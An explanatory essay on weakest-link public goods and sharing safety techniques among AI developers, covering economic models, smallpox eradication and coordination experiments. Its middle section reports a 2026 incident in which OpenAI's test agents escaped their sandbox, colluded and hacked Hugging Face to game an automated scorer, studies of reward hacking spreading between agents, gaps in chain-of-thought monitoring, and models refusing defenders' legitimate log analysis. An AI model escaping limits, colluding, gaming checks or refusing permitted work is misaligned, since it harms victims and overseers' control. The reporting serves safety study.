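# Weakest-link safety and the sharing of safety techniques among AI developers

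## How one careless developer can decide everyone's safety

In weakest-link safety, the least careful member of a group sets the level of protection for the whole group. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with the story of Anarchia, a circular island prone to flooding, where each household chooses how high a dike to build along its own stretch of shore. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four owners. If all four build high, the island cannot flood, but if one builds low, the whole island floods and the other three have wasted what they spent on building higher.

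Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the organisations that train AI models, may be in a similar position. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI (the most capable models), one careless developer could devastate the entire industry. Its competitors would bear most of the losses, so the careless developer has a strong incentive to cut corners.

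When one developer is careless, a careful developer can take even more care itself, which may achieve little, or help the careless one. A safety technique is a method, tool, dataset or practice that lowers the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Safety transfer means deliberately giving such a technique to another developer, through publication, a licence, a tool or direct help. The economics of shared protection describes when this benefits the giver.

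### Three rules for combining contributions

A public good benefits everyone, whoever provides it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A dry island is a public good because a household that built no flood defences stays as dry as its neighbours, without making them any less dry. Public goods tempt people to free ride, which means contributing little because they will benefit from others' contributions anyway.

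How strong that temptation is depends on how the individual contributions combine. Economists before Hirshleifer had simply added them up, and Hirshleifer set two other rules beside the sum. If xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, the rules are:

- Summation good: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link good: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot good: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

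In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' total work, defence is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and its lowest point decides whether the defence holds, defence is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a best-shot good.

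Few real cases fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. In a correction to the original paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for cases between the sum and the minimum: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with the contributions ranked from smallest to largest. The formula gives the ordinary sum if every weight w is 1, and the strict minimum if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If the weights decline along the ranking, it describes what Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a "weaker-link" good, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. They regard the strict extremes as uncommon among international problems. In pest control, for instance, a farmer who does more than the least diligent neighbour still gains a little.

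### Who does the work

Varian's model shows what self-interested people will do under each rule. Two people choose efforts x₁ and x₂. Each unit of effort costs person i an amount cᵢ, and person i receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(X), which rises with X, but by less and less. Person i therefore picks the effort that makes

P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

as large as possible. Someone acting alone would keep adding effort until the value of a little more, vᵢP′(x), had fallen to its cost, cᵢ. This stopping point, which Varian writes x̄ᵢ, depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ. People with a higher ratio want more safety.

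Suppose P(X) = 1 − e^(−X) and each unit of effort costs either person 1. The careful person values a working system at 20, and the careless person values it at 4. Working alone, the careful person would stop at 3.0 units of effort, for a 95% chance that the system works, and the careless person would stop at 1.4 units, for a 75% chance.

| Rule | Careful person's effort | Careless person's effort | Chance that the system works |
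|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| Minimum | 1.4 or less | the same | 75% or less |

When safety depends on the sum of two people's efforts, or only on the larger effort, the person who gains more from safety relative to its cost does all the work and the other free rides. When safety depends on the smaller effort, neither can free ride, because a person who contributes nothing leaves both with no safety. But the careful person has no reason to exceed the careless one's effort, so the person who gains less from safety relative to its cost limits how safe both can be.

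The table says "or less" because any matched pair of efforts between 0 and 1.4 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither person gains by changing course alone. If one person does nothing, the other's best reply is to do nothing too. Both would prefer the top of the range, and Hirshleifer expected people to settle there. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that the same range of equilibria exists for any number of players, but they doubt that the best one is a safe prediction. They approached the strict minimum gradually, through weaker-link goods that each have a single equilibrium, and found that this equilibrium did not usually lead to the best one. People in laboratory experiments often fail to reach it too. Varian's remedy is to have one person move first where the other can see it, which leaves only the best equilibrium. Visible early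 commitment can therefore bring a group to the highest effort in the range, but it does not raise that limit.

In the numerical example the ceiling is too low, because the two people's combined payoff is highest when each puts in 2.5 units, which gives a 92% chance of success. Raising the chance from 75% to 92% would leave the careless person 0.43 worse off and the careful person 2.23 better off. The careful person could compensate the careless one for the whole loss and still gain 1.80, which is the basic economic argument for helping a weak link.

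The problem depends on developers having different costs and benefits. Varian finds that when all members of a group have the same costs and benefits, what they choose separately is also best for them jointly. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, reach the same result in a more general model, and find that unequal members need transfers to sustain anything better than what they would do separately. If newcomers vary in their costs, reliability also tends to fall as a weakest-link group grows, because each newcomer may be the new weakest member.

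*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. AI developers probably differ a good deal in how much they would lose from such a delay and how much they would lose from a disaster. A company that is behind its rivals and short of money has more to lose from delay, and may have less to lose from a disaster.

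### Why AI risk is seldom a strict minimum

On Hirshleifer's island, extra height anywhere but at the lowest point is worth nothing. AI risk is usually less absolute. Suppose that any one of several developers could cause a catastrophe, and that developer i does so in a given year with probability pᵢ. If the failures are independent, the world gets through the year only if every developer does, and the total risk is

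1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the developers are multiplied together.

Suppose four careful developers each have a risk of 0.1% a year and a fifth has a risk of 5%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The total risk is 5.4% a year. Halving the risk of all four careful developers lowers the total only to 5.2%, while halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 2.9%. Even if the four became perfectly safe, the total would still be 5%.

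For small probabilities, the formula gives nearly the sum of the individual risks, so removing a tenth of a percentage point from any developer's risk helps about equally. The fifth developer matters most because it has far more risk left to remove, and its first reductions are probably the easiest. This makes AI safety a weaker-link good in Arce and Sandler's sense, and the priority can change. Once the fifth developer's risk falls to about 0.4%, which is the combined risk of the other four, halving the risk of those four does as much good as halving the fifth's.

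The size of pᵢ depends on a developer's capability as well as its care. A reckless developer with weak models may pose less danger than a fairly careful one at the frontier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model of two competing firms in which the danger grows with how far the leader's capabilities have outrun the state of safety, so the risk comes from the leading firm.

Failures may also not be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a review of safety techniques, warns that a wide range of them may share failure modes. If several developers rely on one method, a flaw in it can make all their systems fail together. If each developer's own risk stays the same, this does not make a first accident more likely, but the careful developers' systems may fail just when people need them to contain the damage.

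### Discovering a technique and applying it everywhere

The phrase "AI safety" covers two goods, discovering safety techniques and applying them. Discovering a technique is close to a best-shot good, because once one group has found a method that works, a second and poorer method adds little. Arce and Sandler would qualify this slightly. They count vaccines as "better-shot" goods, since the world gained from having both the Salk and the Sabin vaccine against polio. Applying a technique is close to a weakest-link good, because a method that four developers use does not make the fifth one's models any safer.

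Discovering safety techniques and applying them call for different arrangements. It is efficient to leave discovery to the most capable and most motivated developers, even if everyone else free rides. But free riding doesn't work for application, because the careless developer has to apply the techniques itself. The COVID-19 pandemic involved the same division. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), a study of the pandemic's public goods, treats developing an effective vaccine as a best-shot task. Getting doses to people in poor countries remained a separate problem.

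The case for safety transfer is that a recipient that no longer has to invent a method has a lower cost of effort, so it is willing to make more effort. The careful developer has already made the discovery, and passing it on may cost little. In the two-person example, halving the careless person's cost raises the ceiling from 75% to 87.5%. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that when players do not know one another's costs, lowering even one player's cost of contributing benefits all of them, provided that they coordinate on the best equilibrium. The argument assumes that the recipient does not respond to the added safety by taking bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation.

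### Four ways to raise the lowest contribution

Help can take the form of a technique or money. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared the two in a game where two countries first decide what to give each other and then how much to spend on the shared good. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, set out a version of the game with explicit solutions.

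A rich country has 8 units of wealth and a poor one has 2. Each is willing to spend up to half its wealth on its dike. Without a gift, both build their dikes to a height of 1. The rich country does best by giving the poor one 1.33 units, after which both build to 1.67. This gift is a sixth of its wealth, but it leaves the rich country better off, so self-interest is enough to motivate it. Giving stops being worthwhile for the rich country once the poor one holds more than a third of the total wealth.

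Help in kind, where the rich country builds part of the poor one's dike, leads to exactly the same result as a gift of money in this case, because the poor country reduces its own building and spends the difference on itself. The results differ when the wealth gap is wider. With wealth of 9 and 1, a gift of money again produces dikes of 1.67, while help in kind produces dikes of 2.25, though the poor country would have preferred the money. Help in kind produces higher dikes here because the poor country then contributes nothing, so it can't cut back any further.

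On balance, AI developers do better to help a rival in kind, by sharing safety techniques, than to give it money. The rival can spend money on more powerful models, and a developer that has already worked out a technique can usually supply it more cheaply than the rival could reproduce it. But help in kind has a drawback when there are several possible donors. Caparrós and Finus observe that it basically makes the outcome depend on the sum of contributions again, rather than on the smallest one, because any donor can now fill the gap. In *COVID-19 Activities*, this means that each rich country would rather another one paid, and the prospects get worse as the number of possible donors grows.

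Rules can also raise the minimum, but Varian shows that their design matters. If the law makes one party compensate the other in full after every failure, however much care the first party took, the second has no reason to make an effort. Under the minimum rule, that lack of effort is enough to make the system fail. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a court sets a standard of due care and only a party that fell below it pays. If the court sets the standard at the level that is best for the group, each party does best by meeting it when the other does. The standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many possible. This requires a court with power over every party, which developers in different countries do not have.

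The last option is to exclude a careless developer from training dangerous models. In the five-developer example, this would cut the total risk from 5.4% to 0.4%, a larger reduction than any amount of help could achieve short of making the fifth developer as safe as the rest. Exclusion also requires the most power, because someone must be able to deny the developer computing hardware, staff or legal permission. The attempt may fail and leave the developer hostile and unwilling to accept help.

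### Who paid for the end of smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the best-known success in raising the lowest contribution. Barrett explains in *Eradication versus control* that the success of such a campaign depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. By 1967 rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, but it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries that year, and rich countries kept vaccinating to protect themselves. Poor countries also had a motive to eliminate the disease. India stood to gain about $150 million a year, roughly as much as the United States, for an extra cost of about $17 million. It had already tried but failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

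International funding for the campaign was about $100 million over roughly ten years. The world gained about $1.35 billion a year in benefits, which Barrett converts into a return of roughly 450 to 1. Rich countries paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from the developing world. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, estimates that international donors paid $98 million and the countries where the disease was still circulating paid $200 million. Much of that $200 million was not new money, and the main change was that these countries spent it better. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the campaign for the World Health Organization (WHO), as writing that, with few exceptions, they spent "little more than what they were already spending" on control.

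Even so, the donors held back. Barrett calculates that the United States could have paid the whole international bill alone and earned fifty times what it spent. It gave more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped other countries would contribute and thought it fair that they should, and that each American stood to gain too little to lobby hard. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that the effort "very nearly failed", although theory gave no reason to expect free riding. A careful developer may therefore fail to help a rival even when helping is clearly in its own interest, especially if several careful developers could each leave the job to the others.

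### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, matches each of the three rules to a kind of AI safety work. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, so every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI needs them. Breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, are best-shot goods, for which the paper favors concentrating resources and then distributing the results.

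Blomquist and colleagues also find that AI safety fits the idea of a public good poorly in several ways. Safe AI may benefit everyone, but the means of producing it are often not available to everyone, because patents and secrecy can keep a technique from others, and computing power and skilled researchers are scarce. A safety technique thus becomes a public good only when its owner shares it, and the owner has reasons to hesitate. Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies will invest less in safety research if they expect to share their advances while paying for them alone. If so, sharing safety techniques could slow the discovery of new ones.

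Another concern is that calling safety a global good suggests it is everyone's job, which may take pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the risk. The five-developer example supports this objection, since equal effort from every developer achieves very little when some create much more danger than others. Countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere may also see safety requirements as an unfair limit on their own development, much as poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry.

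The strongest objection to safety transfer is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A developer that receives a safety technique may become a stronger competitor of the donor, whereas a country that received smallpox vaccine did not do so in any way the donor had cause to fear. Better interpretability, meaning a better understanding of what goes on inside a model, can improve oversight but also help developers build more powerful applications. This capability spillover, the part of a safety transfer that makes the recipient's systems more powerful or more marketable, varies in size from one technique to another. Blomquist and colleagues think that developers can largely separate some safety work from capabilities, including test protocols, incident response procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They think technical alignment research and reliability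 improvements are much harder to separate, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is also a better product.

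## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, often alongside other agents. No one at OpenAI had told these agents to attack anyone. The attack is a well-documented case for testing the weakest-link argument's assumption that one developer's lapse can harm others who did nothing wrong.

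### Six days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both limits, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and then attacked other companies' systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July 2026, played a smaller part.

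OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR and Redwood told the journalist Forlini, for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test they were trying to pass. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

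OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as its own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
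| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | The agents get back in contact and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the evaluation |
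| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible and says so publicly |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that separates real warnings from everyday noise. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. Other victims included a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI also counted four accounts that the agents had used on four other services.

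The agents also breached OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They did not affect customer data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. The Alabama attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

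OpenAI may have lost more from the delay to its research. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that run had still not started on 26 August. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It did so partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy.

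The premise holds in this case, since a lapse at one developer harmed companies that had no part in its test. But OpenAI was among the most capable and best-funded developers in the world and had a great deal to lose from an accident, so it does not fit the usual picture of a weak link as a struggling company with little to lose.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented the attack, but did not apply them to this evaluation. Its customers' models run with standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions and filters for dangerous requests. In OpenAI's later tests on ExploitGym, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These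 covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This accounts for the missing filters, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks. But an alert to staff would not have lowered any model's score, so the monitors were more likely left off because of their cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

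The claim about the monitors needs some caution because it comes from tests that OpenAI itself ran, after the event, on the system it was using in August. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

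A safety transfer would not have helped with any of this. Such a transfer saves the recipient the work of inventing a method, which OpenAI had already done. The remaining burden was running the monitors everywhere and stopping work when they raised an alarm, and a rival cannot take that on by publishing a paper. Inspection suits the problem better. Anthropic, the rival developer that makes the Claude models, has since promised to admit outside evaluators who would check whether it follows its own safety practices.

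OpenAI did lack a reliable way to train agents to stop when a task looks impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI is now building training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. A rival probably could not have supplied a finished method in July, because Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

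The incident also shows that the weakest link can be a single activity within a developer. OpenAI was fairly careful with the models it sold but much less careful with one internal test, and the harm came from that test. A developer's own safety is therefore partly a weakest-link good, since it depends in part on the least protected thing the developer runs. Ranking developers by their average care would not have revealed this weakness.

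### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

The agents' failures were linked, whereas the formula for total risk in the previous section treats failures as independent. OpenAI lists four patterns of behaviour that led to the attack, one of which is that agents adopted goals from one another. For example, one agent hesitated to act against Hugging Face because the step was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board never joined the attack.

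An investigation after the fact cannot show what each agent would have done alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by breaking its rules and writing code to get past the faulty test.

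Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier work, with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

On these figures, contact between agents can turn a small risk into a weakest-link problem, in which one agent's cheating spreads to nearly the whole team. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time and have no contact, about one will cheat on average, and the chance that at least one does is 69%. If the check accepts one agent's cheat, all the others see it, and 94% of them copy it, then about 15 of the 16 will cheat.

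Part of the fault lay with the check. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. OpenAI's training may have had a similar effect. Some models were rewarded after getting around the limits of their environment, and OpenAI thinks this may have strengthened the habit. However, rewards in training change the model itself, while Vaid's agents changed their behaviour without any change to the model.

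Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been caught. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. This is probably because the record gave agents a working method as well as a sign of approval, and a rejection withdraws only the approval. Anyone running many agents would therefore do better to hide a cheat from the others than to mark it as wrong.

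Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and 64 others were always honest. None of the work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective once the check had approved the cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

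Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In the networks, however, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, so the behaviour is not inevitable. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The networks all ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is therefore still unknown whether one company's agents would spread cheating to another's, which will matter more as agents from different developers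 work together.

Before the attack, Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) had described such dangers in general terms. It divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination means that agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and collusion means that they cooperate when people do not want them to. The Hugging Face attack was mainly collusion, though the agents also got in one another's way. The paper also names conditions that make failures more likely. Three of them fit this case, and tests of one agent at a time would miss all three. Network effects let a behaviour pass along the connections between agents, as in Vaid's networks. Emergent agency means that a group shows goals or abilities that its members lack, and some of OpenAI's agents dropped their own tasks to gather access and information for what they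 called the "swarm". Multi-agent security covers weaknesses that appear only when many agents act together.

### Can strong defenders make up for a careless developer?

One can also read the incident as a reason to worry less about the weakest link. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions accomplished nothing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Strong defences also work against every attacker, including criminals and developers who would refuse help.

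But the damage was small partly because the agents weren't trying to cause it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report noted that the attackers sent destructive commands to its cloud services only as simulations. An attacker that wanted to do damage would have run them for real. Hugging Face's success also did not stop the agents at their source. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access there.

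Hugging Face's engineers wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The engineers then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

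One careful developer's safeguard thus hindered the response to another developer's lapse. OpenAI's agents were working with reduced refusals, while the defenders had to use models with the full set. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Developers could also approve trusted defenders in advance and give them fuller access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the attack.

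Open-weight models can help defenders, but a model that helps a company under attack without refusing its requests will help an attacker in the same way. In the week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open defensive tools. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove open models' safeguards, and that many observers put these models only three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack.

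The main attempt to strengthen defenders in advance is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic restricted the model and gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software. This help in kind goes to possible victims instead of a careless rival. When one organisation repairs a widely used program, everyone who uses it can benefit, which brings this part of defence close to a best-shot good. However, users who don't install the repair remain as exposed as before.

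It is hard to say how much the programme helped defenders. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders probably need to find flaws more than to exploit them, since they cannot repair a flaw they don't know about. The head start also lasted only about two months before Anthropic opened a model of the same class to general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). OpenAI's agents attacked a month later and still found previously unknown flaws. However, that is only one attack, and no one can count the attacks that Glasswing may have prevented.

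Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, forecasts that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei presents this as a worry and gives no calculation for it. The forecast assumes that agents become more capable while remaining as misaligned as OpenAI's were, and it leaves open how much defenders will improve in that time. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the July attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found.

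The choice between strengthening defenders and making developers more careful depends on how many there are of each. A monitor at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, Modal's customer and every other possible target at once, whereas each target has to maintain its own defences. As long as only a few companies can build agents this capable, prevention at those companies probably takes fewer resources. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone who downloads one could then launch such an attack, however careful the leading developers are.

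## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link games

Varian's model does not determine which of many possible effort levels people will settle at under the minimum rule. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this question by paying volunteers, mostly students, according to the lowest contribution in their group.

The early results were encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested public goods whose level depends on the sum, the minimum or the maximum of individual contributions. Theory predicts the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. Subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed these predictions when they contributed in turn, but got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal when they contributed at the same time. This fits Varian's advice to have one person move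 first. However, according to Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, the success came from groups of just two people.

### Why large groups sink to the bottom

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment with much larger groups, and many later studies copied its design. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how it worked. Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds without talking. In each round everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7, and in most sessions the experimenters then announced only the lowest choice. Each person earned

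$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each person earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Free riding loses money, because a person who drops to 6 while the others stay at 7 saves $0.10 in effort but loses $0.20 in benefit. High effort is risky, though, because a person who chooses 7 in a group whose lowest effort is 1 earns only $0.10.

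Weber (2006) reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest effort in all seven large groups was 1 from the fourth round on. Of the 14 pairs that played the same game, 12 reached the highest effort level. Weber also collected results from several similar experiments, in which success declined quickly as group size increased.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
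|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A simplified version of the game, in which people consider only efforts of 7 and 1, explains the pattern. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and $0.10 if anyone does not, so it is better only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, each person therefore needs to be more than 50% sure that their partner will choose 7, while in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each needs to be about 95% sure of every one of the other 14.

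The two early experiments are therefore compatible. The minimum rule removes the temptation to free ride in a group of any size, as Harrison and Hirshleifer found, but the confidence members need in one another rises steeply as the group grows.

When Van Huyck and colleagues had people play in pairs, the small group size was not enough on its own to produce high effort. Effort showed no clear trend when people got a new partner every round, but 90% of subjects reached 7, the highest effort level, within seven rounds when partners stayed together. Keeping the same partner probably helps because a person can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to encourage the other to raise their effort.

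In their survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They cite experiments in which effort rose when the game lasted longer or when people could raise their effort in small steps. Some of the evidence from Riedl and colleagues supports this view. When groups of eight people played for 30 rounds and could look up everyone's past choices, three of the eight groups reached the highest effort and held it for about a dozen rounds. Four others fell to the lowest level, however, and in groups of 24 the lowest effort was 1 in every round. The survey's optimism seems justified for small groups with time to experiment, but not for large ones.

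### Cheaper effort and higher rewards

In the simplified game, the confidence a person needs before choosing 7 equals the cost of a unit of effort divided by its benefit, here $0.10 divided by $0.20. Lowering the cost should therefore make people more willing to choose 7. Van Huyck and colleagues tested this by making effort free for the same large groups after their effort had collapsed. In the first round 84% of subjects chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did.

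Removing the cost of effort is the closest these experiments come to a safety transfer, which also lowers the recipient's cost of effort. But the improvement disappeared when the experimenters restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% of subjects were choosing the lowest effort. Choosing 7 when it costs nothing is poor evidence that a person will choose it when it costs something. A donated safety technique would therefore have to stay cheap to use, and a one-off subsidy might achieve little.

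A partial cut in cost also helps large groups less than small ones. When the cost is halved, the required chance that everyone else chooses 7 falls from 50% to 25%. That is a big change for a pair, but a member of a group of 15 must still be about 91% sure that each of the others will choose 7.

Higher rewards have a similar effect. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the payoff for coordinating at the top and left the payoff at the bottom unchanged. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination succeeded more often as the top became more attractive. Riedl and colleagues report that such incentives improved results in groups of four but did not get them to the best outcome.

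### Slow growth and choice of partners

Many firms coordinate far more than 15 people, and Weber suspected that they can because they started small. In Weber's experiment, two people played first and others joined at announced times, almost always one by one, until there were 12. Five comparison groups that started with all 12 members fell to an effort of 1. In nine of the groups that grew, newcomers could see the results of every earlier round. When these nine groups reached 12 members, three still had a lowest effort of 7, three had a lowest effort between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1.

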